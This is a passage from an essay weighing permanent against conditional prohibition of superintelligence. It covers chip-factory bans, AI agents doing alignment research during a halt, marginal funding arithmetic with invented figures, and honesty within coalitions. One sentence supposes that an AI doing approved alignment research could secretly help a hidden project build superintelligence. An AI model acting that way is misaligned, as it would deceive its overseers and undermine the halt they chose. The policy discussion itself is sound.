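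This dispute has to be settled before a halt is in place. A treaty either exempts a joint project or doesn't, and countries may want to know which before they give up their own projects. The claim that both goals call for the same actions now is therefore weaker for people drafting a treaty than for people campaigning for one.

Chip factories raise a similar problem. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett writes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, he calculates, progress at that rate could return them to their old price within about a decade. This is less of a worry if governments close the factories and stop the research behind that progress, so a permanent prohibitionist might want them to do both. But every major chip-making country would have to take part. Barnett compares AI development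 to tax havens, which survive because each country gains by undercutting the others, and a country that kept its chip factories might gain far more than a tax haven does.

Conditional prohibitionists have more to lose from dismantling chip factories. They may need chips for tool AI and for the experiments that would show whether the exit condition had been met. Rebuilding a leading factory would take years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers would have found other work by then. Of the five decisions, dismantling comes closest to a step that people who eventually want superintelligence should refuse, although it would not make superintelligence impossible. They could accept a cap on chip production instead, as in MIRI's draft agreement.

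During a halt, AI systems might do alignment research with very little computing. In the Anthropic study of August 2026, the agents trained small models on one chip for about half an hour per run. If that chip was roughly as fast as an H100, each run took about 2 × 10^18 operations, about 1/5,000 of the amount at which MIRI's draft starts requiring permission. Limits on training would therefore not stop such work, but limits on how people use existing models might. In the press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar says his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Anthropic's agents arguably had some of that capacity, since they chose the training methods and ran the training themselves.

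Builders would see a ban on using AI systems for alignment research as a waste of the halt. Conditional prohibitionists would allow this research only with systems that people can control, and they disagree about whether such systems could solve the hard parts. Permanent prohibitionists need the results only if the ban fails, and they have to worry that a system that does alignment research for an approved team could help a secret project build superintelligence.

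### Where an extra dollar does most good

Deciding which goal is right doesn't settle how to spend money or a career. Suppose someone thinks alignment research is three times as promising as work on a prohibition. They expect that doubling the money for alignment would raise the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points, and that doubling the money for prohibition would raise it by one. If alignment already receives $400 million a year and prohibition $20 million (both figures are invented), another $1 million adds

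- alignment: 3 × log₂(401/400) ≈ 0.011 percentage points
- prohibition: 1 × log₂(21/20) ≈ 0.070 percentage points.

The extra money does more than six times as much good in the field this person finds less promising. That field remains the better choice until its funding reaches a third of alignment's, or about $133 million. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* uses the same reasoning to argue for funding work to stop the race.

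Neglect matters only if the neglected work can achieve something, and doubling the budget for prohibition work would add nothing if no amount of campaigning could produce a worldwide ban. In this example, though, alignment is the better use of the money only if doubling prohibition work is expected to add less than about 0.15 percentage points. Funders may also have avoided a field because earlier grants achieved little, so a small budget is not by itself a sign of a good opportunity.

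Careers differ from donations because people are much better at some jobs than at others. In this example, a machine learning researcher who would be ten times as effective at alignment as at designing treaties should choose alignment, since ten times 0.011 is more than 0.070. They could still give money to people who are trying to stop the race, as a commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests.

Some work helps one goal and harms the other, which is a problem for anyone unsure which goal is right. Funding a joint superintelligence project might do a lot of good if a safe superintelligence is worth having, but might be disastrous if nobody should ever build one. Funding verification or security against theft carries much less of that risk.

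A mixed portfolio works when its parts cover different outcomes, or when one part produces something another needs. One participant in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* wants as much international coordination and as fast technical progress as possible, expecting too little of each but hoping that the two together will be enough. This is reasonable if the two efforts are fairly independent, but it fails if alignment work persuades governments that they don't need a halt. In the example above, the gain from another $1 million of alignment research disappears if the research sets back the campaign for a prohibition by an amount that would take about $150,000 of campaigning to undo.

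Alignment researchers can reduce this damage by saying publicly that they would prefer a halt if they thought one was achievable. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* criticizes the many people who think a halt would be good but are reluctant to say so because they don't expect one. A low chance of success may justify working on something else, but it doesn't justify hiding one's opinion.

Tsvi, a participant in both discussions, doubts that many people sincerely hold a mixed position.

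In the replies to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one person described a group that is deeply uncertain and tries to get both strategies enough resources. Someone answered that this group is "fake", because almost nobody who claims to belong to it should be treated as a member when funders hand out money. Another commenter objected that a view can be confused or unusual without being insincere. Neither side offered evidence, but a funder could look at what applicants do, such as whether they have publicly supported a halt or worked for a company that lobbied against one.

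### Leaving the end goal unstated

The Statement on Superintelligence attracted people with different final goals partly because it left much open. Tegmark deliberately postponed the legal wording, and one person who replied supported him, arguing that far more people share the goal than agree on how to reach it.

Being specific does lose supporters. One person who had signed the 2023 warning about extinction would happily have signed the Statement if it had asked only for a consensus on safety, but rejected the requirement for public buy-in, citing smallpox vaccination and seat belt laws as good things that the public had widely opposed. A supporter of a permanent ban might instead object that the Statement allows superintelligence at all, even once the public and the scientists agree.

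Another commenter welcomed the Statement for breaking up a "conflationary alliance", a group that stays together only because its members use the same words for different aims. The term "AI safety" had covered both people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who were building it. But "prohibition" can hide a similar disagreement, since it covers both people who want to stop permanently and people who want to stop until it is safe to proceed.

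Allies can honestly sign a text that doesn't mention their final goals if they state those goals when asked. A campaigner who wanted a permanent ban would be dishonest, though, to recruit safety researchers by promising them a temporary one. The main supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill have been fairly candid. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office used the word "permanently" when it announced the bill, and Scholz made clear how far his support went.

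Not saying how long a ban should last can cause trouble later, even when the silence is honest. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that campaigning for a pause without specifying its length could make an indefinite one more likely, because other people can take over the demand for their own reasons. A law that doesn't say how it ends is therefore riskier for people who eventually want superintelligence than for people who want a permanent ban. Supporters of a permanent ban instead risk losing many of their allies as soon as alignment research seems to succeed.

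American campaigners against alcohol had a similar problem. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and some of its supporters expected beer and light wine to remain legal. Later that year Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which outlawed both. The vague wording had let the strictest campaigners set the terms of a ban that other supporters had already agreed to. Prohibition ended in 1933 for several reasons, including crime and the government's need for tax revenue, so its end can't be blamed on the vague wording alone.

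Allies who can't agree on a final goal could agree on a procedure for choosing one. A law might require a public review every ten years, specify who conducts it, and keep the ban in force unless Congress votes to end it. Conditional prohibitionists would get a regular chance to present evidence of safety, and permanent prohibitionists would keep the ban if Congress did nothing. They would still argue about who should conduct the review and how large a majority should be needed to end the ban, but they would do so before the law passed, while each side still needed the other's votes.
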